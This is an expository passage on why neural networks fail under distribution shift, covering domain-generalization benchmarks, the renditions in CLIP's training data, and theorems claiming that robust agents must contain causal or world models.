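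In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) give one explanation for a reversal, which requires some wrong labels in the training set and many *nuisance features*, which carry no real information about the answer. A network can fit the wrong labels by using nuisance features to distinguish those examples from the rest. This may do little harm until a shift changes these features. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's error after the shift must be large. They add that a shortcut can increase the harm by hiding the more complex true signal, so that more features become nuisance features.

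These exceptions weaken a useful method. If the line holds, one can estimate a network's accuracy on new data without knowing any of the correct answers. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), the share of pictures on which two networks agree follows the same line as their accuracy. One can therefore find the line by measuring agreement between many pairs of networks, which takes no labels, and use it to convert a network's held-out accuracy into an estimate for the new data. But in *Accuracy on the Curve*, a shortcut pushed agreement above accuracy. Two networks with the same shortcut can agree and both be wrong, so the estimate is likely to be too high in the cases where a warning is most needed.

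Researchers can only plot the shifts they have data for, so it is hard to say how often the line fails in practice. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that a later benchmark, NICO++, showed that the earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. The long list of shifts with a clear line may therefore be less varied than it looks.

### Special training methods

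Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to keep networks accurate after a shift. A typical test uses PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train the network on three of the styles and test it on the fourth.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a common test with seven such datasets, to compare the methods under equal conditions. They found that a careful implementation of ordinary training, which just reduces the average loss over all the training pictures, did as well as the best of the special methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* concludes that the gains in earlier papers came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

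Choosing a method's settings is one of the difficulties. Picking the settings that work best on sketches uses images that were supposed to be unseen, but settings picked using the other three styles may suit only those styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

Some later methods do get higher scores. This is part of a comparison on PACS in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), where each column gives the accuracy on a style that the network had not trained on:

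| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 83.0% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 85.2% | 76.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| SAGM | 87.5% | 80.7% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| GMoE | 89.9% | 83.7% | 98.9% | 76.7% | 87.3% |

IRM, a well-known method that looks for features with the same relation to the answer in every training style, did worse than ordinary training. GMoE had the best average but did not improve on sketches. It also uses a different kind of network, which sends different inputs to different sub-networks, so its gains may come more from its design than from its training. SAGM did improve on sketches, though its results there varied by about 3 points.

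### CLIP and the drawings in its training data

More varied training data has made a larger difference. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned to match pictures from the web with their captions. It did far better on sketches, paintings and other test images that had been hard for networks trained on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments that traced this improvement to the make-up of CLIP's training data. The amount of data, the captions and the training objective mattered much less.

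That leaves open whether CLIP learned something general about objects from varied data or whether the data merely included enough sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training pictures especially similar to the test pictures. Networks trained on the rest did almost as well as those trained on the full set, which seemed to favour the idea that CLIP had learned something general.

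Mayilvahanan and colleagues then showed that removing near-copies of the test sketches had not removed the styles themselves. At least 6.4 per cent of the cleaned training set, millions of pictures, still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar *renditions*, compared with only 0.4 per cent of ImageNet by the same strict count.

To remove the styles, the researchers labelled thousands of web pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used the labels to train a classifier that sorted the rest. This left 57 million photographs. They trained CLIP from scratch on that set and on other sets of the same size. They then tested each model on a set of photographs and a set of renditions, after removing pictures of the wrong kind from both.

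| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of between 4 million and 57 million pictures. The researchers reasonably expect a similar relative loss with larger training sets, but this is untested.

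The remaining 17.8 per cent is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, so networks do learn something about drawings from photographs. Networks trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But the 17.8 per cent may be slightly too high, because the sorting classifier was about 98 per cent precise, and so around a million of the 57 million "photographs" may not have been photographs.

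Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". CLIP does recognise sketches it has never seen, which is enough for someone who only wants a network that recognises sketches. But those sketches fall within its much wider training distribution, so its success on them gives little assurance about a style that is rare on the web. The video generators followed the same pattern.

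This makes the older tests hard to interpret for current models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that standard benchmarks are no longer hard enough for networks like CLIP, possibly because those networks were trained on similar pictures. It proposes a harder test, which fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and then evaluates it on larger changes in appearance and on new classes. Even a harder test must include kinds of pictures that were not in the model's training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could ensure this because they used a public collection and trained their own networks. If a developer keeps its training pictures secret, outside researchers can measure how well its model recognises sketches, but they can't tell whether sketches are out-of-distribution for it.

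## What good performance under many shifts requires: the theorems

In the experiments so far, researchers trained a system, changed the conditions and measured how much accuracy it lost. Several recent theorems instead assume that a system performs well however conditions change, and show that it must then have a model of the process behind its data. How much this establishes depends heavily on the theorems' conditions and on what "have" means. The theorems consider changing conditions because data from a single unchanging source leave some questions about that source open.

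### One set of records, two causes

Suppose a factory notes every hour whether a machine is hot and whether it is vibrating. The records show these shares of hours:

| | Vibrating | Still |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 40% | 10% |
| Cool | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps heat causes the vibration by loosening a joint, or perhaps vibration causes the heat through friction. With X for the temperature and Y for the vibration, one can write the same table in two ways:

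P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The first form follows the process in which heat comes first, and the second follows the one in which vibration comes first. Each takes three probabilities to state and, if the hours are independent, has a log loss of 1.72 bits per record, however long the factory keeps records. Compression therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Solomonoff's bound doesn't either, because it limits errors in predicting further records, and both forms predict those equally well.

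The two processes give different answers once somebody interferes with the machine:

| | Heat causes vibration | Vibration causes heat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of vibration if someone finds the machine cool | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of vibration if someone cools the machine | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of heat if someone holds the machine still | 50% | 20% |

If vibration causes the heat, cooling the machine leaves the vibration at its usual 50 per cent. A third possibility is that a worn bearing causes both, in which case neither cooling the machine nor holding it still would affect the other problem.

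Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this difficulty is typical. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions into three layers. The first is about seeing, such as how likely a disease is, given a symptom. The second is about doing, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache. The third is about imagining what would have happened otherwise, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every set of causal mechanisms, complete information at one layer leaves some questions at the layers above unanswered. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that, without further assumptions, complete information about the first layer always leaves some questions at the second unanswered.

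Outside knowledge can close the gap, but more data or computing power won't. An engineer who knows that heat cannot shake this machine, and that nothing else affects both readings, can work out the effect of cooling from the original records.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a description of fixed length can answer every question about observations, but answering questions about interventions takes on the order of n² bits for n variables. That is roughly one bit for each pair of variables, and a learner that only compresses observations does not need to store any of these bits. This is a worst case. With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations can rule out some causal explanations.

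### Choices that reveal the causes

Data from one distribution may not reveal the causes, but good decisions under many distributions do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove this for any *agent*, meaning a system that chooses decisions to achieve a goal. A classifier counts, since it chooses a label. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible policy:

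δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

U is the utility, or payoff. Suppose an operator decides each hour whether to run the machine, without seeing either reading. Running it earns 2 if it doesn't vibrate and loses 3 if it does, and stopping it earns nothing. If the chance of vibration is p, running it earns 2 − 5p on average, so she should run it only when p is below 0.4.

Under the usual conditions, p is 0.5, and she stops the machine whichever process she believes in, so her regret is zero. Then somebody cools the machine. If heat causes vibration, p falls to 0.2 and running earns 1 on average, so an operator who believes that vibration causes heat stops the machine and has a regret of 1. If vibration does cause heat, p stays at 0.5, and an operator who wrongly expects cooling to help runs the machine and has a regret of 0.5.

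The theorem requires low regret under every *local intervention* on the environment's variables. Such an intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by holding it at one value or reversing it. The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a known probability. Richens and Everitt make some further assumptions:

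- The variables include every common cause of the others.
- The agent's decision affects its payoff directly, but does not change the environment on which the payoff depends.
- No single policy is best under all conditions, since an agent could then follow it without knowing anything.

Under these assumptions, in almost all environments, the decisions of an agent with zero regret determine the full causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but never their average. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

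The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Imagine an observer who knows the payoffs but not how the machine works, and who wants to find p, the chance of vibration after cooling. He tells the agent that someone will cool the machine with probability q and otherwise force it to vibrate. The total chance of vibration is then

qp + (1 − q)

An agent with no regret switches from running to stopping when this reaches 0.4. If the observer finds the switch at q = 0.75, then 0.75p + 0.25 = 0.4, so p is 0.2 and heat causes vibration. If vibration causes heat, the agent stops the machine even when cooling is certain. The observer then mixes cooling with holding the machine still and finds the switch at q = 0.8, which gives p = 0.5. In both cases, the observer learns the effect of cooling from the agent's decisions alone.

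If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, in the first case it may switch anywhere between q = 0.725 and q = 0.775, so the observer can only place p between about 0.17 and 0.23. To recover a larger model, the observer fixes all but one of the variables at chosen values, measures how the remaining one responds, and works backwards from the payoff. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and recovered the causal model from the agent's decisions.

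The observer in this proof tells the agent which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent that can do without this information could ignore it, so any knowledge needed to adapt with the information is also needed to adapt without it. But even adapting with the information is very demanding, because the agent has to respond well to a description of a change without retraining. The image classifiers, by contrast, received no description of the shifts they faced.

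The theorem also does not show that any training method produces such an agent. If the training data are consistent with either direction of cause, as the factory's records are, no method can use them alone to guarantee low regret under all these shifts. Even unlabelled data from the new conditions can help. If a disease causes a symptom and becomes more common, the symptom does too, and that change is a clue to the direction of cause.

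### Many goals in one world

Requiring that the agent's decision not affect the environment rules out most robots and game players. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites a 2025 extension to sequences of decisions that do affect it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. Its world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The world model is the set of transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

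A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is now a failure rate. An observer can then work out each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an action that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the formula gives these limits on the error:

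| Subgoals | Agent achieves 90% of the best success rate | Agent achieves 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that usually fails at long goals can therefore need a more accurate model than one that usually succeeds at short ones. But the limit on the model's error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare transition. If P is 0.001, the limit for an agent in the first column with 101 subgoals is about 0.005, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible or as several times more likely than it is.

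The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 30 per cent of the time. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: over 100 pushes, the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. It should choose "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. The best possible agent switches at r = 30, so the observer learns the door's probability to within about a hundredth.

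An agent with only one-step goals doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. If it wants the door open immediately, it needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances of success are 90 and 80 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any single transition probability.

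They also tested the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial world. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that the method isn't guaranteed to work in general when the assumption fails, because the same behaviour can look competent in worlds with different transition probabilities. It proposes certifying an agent's model one transition at a time, at the bottlenecks where the agent performs nearly perfectly.

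Achieving many goals in one world requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many shifts. To plan for the factory's machine, an agent needs to know how each action changes the combination of heat and vibration from one hour to the next, but not which of the two causes the other within the hour. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally do not determine this causal direction, which an agent must know to adapt to every shift.

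### Average performance and hidden states

Both theorems assume a limit on the agent's worst performance, which nobody could check for a real system. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces this with a limit on average regret over a set of tests, and allows the agent to choose at random. Each test is a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the event's probability is a distance m from one half, and the agent bets the wrong way with probability w, its regret as a share of the best success rate is

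δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an event with an 80 per cent chance, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 bets the wrong way only 4 per cent of the time. For an event with a 51 per cent chance, it could bet the wrong way three times in four with the same regret. Low average regret therefore requires the agent to know about clear-cut outcomes, but hardly anything about events with a chance near 50 per cent.

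This approach also works when the agent cannot see the full state of the world and has to rely on memory. In the two Othello openings that leave White with the same legal moves, whether Black can play B6 after White plays C6 depends on which opening Black chose. An agent whose memory treats the two boards as the same must bet the same way on both, so if the openings are equally common, it can be right only half the time. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret on such pairs cannot merge them in memory.

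The agent should bet on an event whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent, so even perfect bets do not show how likely it thinks the event is. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 70 per cent lottery but not to an 80 per cent one, its estimate is between 70 and 80 per cent. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

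Counterfactual questions, Pearl's third layer, remain open even then. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. The same half may recover with either treatment, or each treatment may cure exactly the patients the other doesn't. A doctor's best decisions for new patients are the same in both cases, so those decisions can't show whether a patient who died would have survived with the other treatment.

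*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem and shows that an agent needs to handle only a smaller class of goals than the original theorem required. It also gives a case where the transition probabilities cannot be recovered from the agent's behaviour. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on those probabilities.

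*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* also drops the assumption that the agent receives a label for its current task or shift. The agent can rely only on its own experience, so whatever it knows about the world has to be in its memory.

### An older theorem with a stronger title

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator is something like a thermostat. It observes the weather S and chooses a setting R, and S and R together determine the room temperature Z. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that a regulator is "good" if it makes Z as predictable as possible and uses no unnecessary randomness. The first condition only requires predictability, so a thermostat that always keeps the room at 350°F would meet it.

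Conant and Ashby prove that a good regulator always responds to the same weather with the same setting. If it sometimes chose settings that led to different temperatures in the same weather, it could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the setting that leads to the more common temperature. If two settings lead to the same temperature, the regulator has no need to choose between them at random.

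This is much weaker than the title suggests. A thermostat stuck on one setting is a good regulator if that setting happens to give the same temperature in all weathers, even though the thermostat's state carries no information about the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2021) repairs the result by replacing predictability with expected utility, allowing for imperfect knowledge and using a stricter definition of "model". In its final version, the regulator has to summarise its observations before it is given one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough, the summary has to keep all the information in the observations about the system's state. The stuck thermostat fails because no single setting suits every goal.

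### What it means to contain a model

The newer theorems avoid Conant and Ashby's mistake, but saying that an agent "contains" a model still overstates what they prove. An observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour by asking it enough questions. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much information about the world an optimal policy must carry, but makes no claim about the form of that information.

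Data can contain the information needed to build a model without being a model. Tycho Brahe's records of the position of Mars were lists of numbers, but they contained enough information for Kepler to find the planet's elliptical orbit. In these theorems, the observer's algorithm has a role similar to Kepler's, since it sets the questions, finds the switches and calculates the probabilities.

A vast table with a good response to every shift would therefore qualify as a world model. The theorems concern only the decision for each input, and the observer would find the same switches between decisions in the table as in an agent that reasons about causes. Nayebi's result about memory has the same gap. An agent that stores its entire history never merges two histories, so it meets the condition without summarising anything. The table would not count as a world model under the stricter definition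 that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed for neural networks.

But the table would have to be enormous. In an environment with ten yes-or-no variables, a local intervention can leave each variable alone, reverse it, or fix it at yes or no, which gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Mixing two of these at a time, in steps of one per cent, gives more than 50 trillion cases. A causal model of the same environment needs at most 1,023 probabilities and a diagram. Someone would also have to fill in the table, either by trying every case or by working out the answers from a causal model.

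The theorems show that an agent that copes with enough shifts must have the information in a causal model, but not that it stores this information compactly. The argument from compression gives a reason for compact storage, but on data from one distribution it gives no reason to include the causes. Together, they make a reasonable case that a learner under pressure to handle many shifts would end up with something like a causal model. They do not prove it, because training does not find the shortest description, and Othello-GPT seems to track its board with a large collection of local rules.

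In these proofs, the range of tasks an agent must handle matters far more than its accuracy at any one of them. The operator makes perfect decisions under the usual conditions without knowing what causes the vibration, and an agent can be perfect at every one-step goal without knowing a single transition probability. But an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals with up to 1,001 subgoals must contain enough information to predict the stiff door to within 0.06. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its tasks never test.
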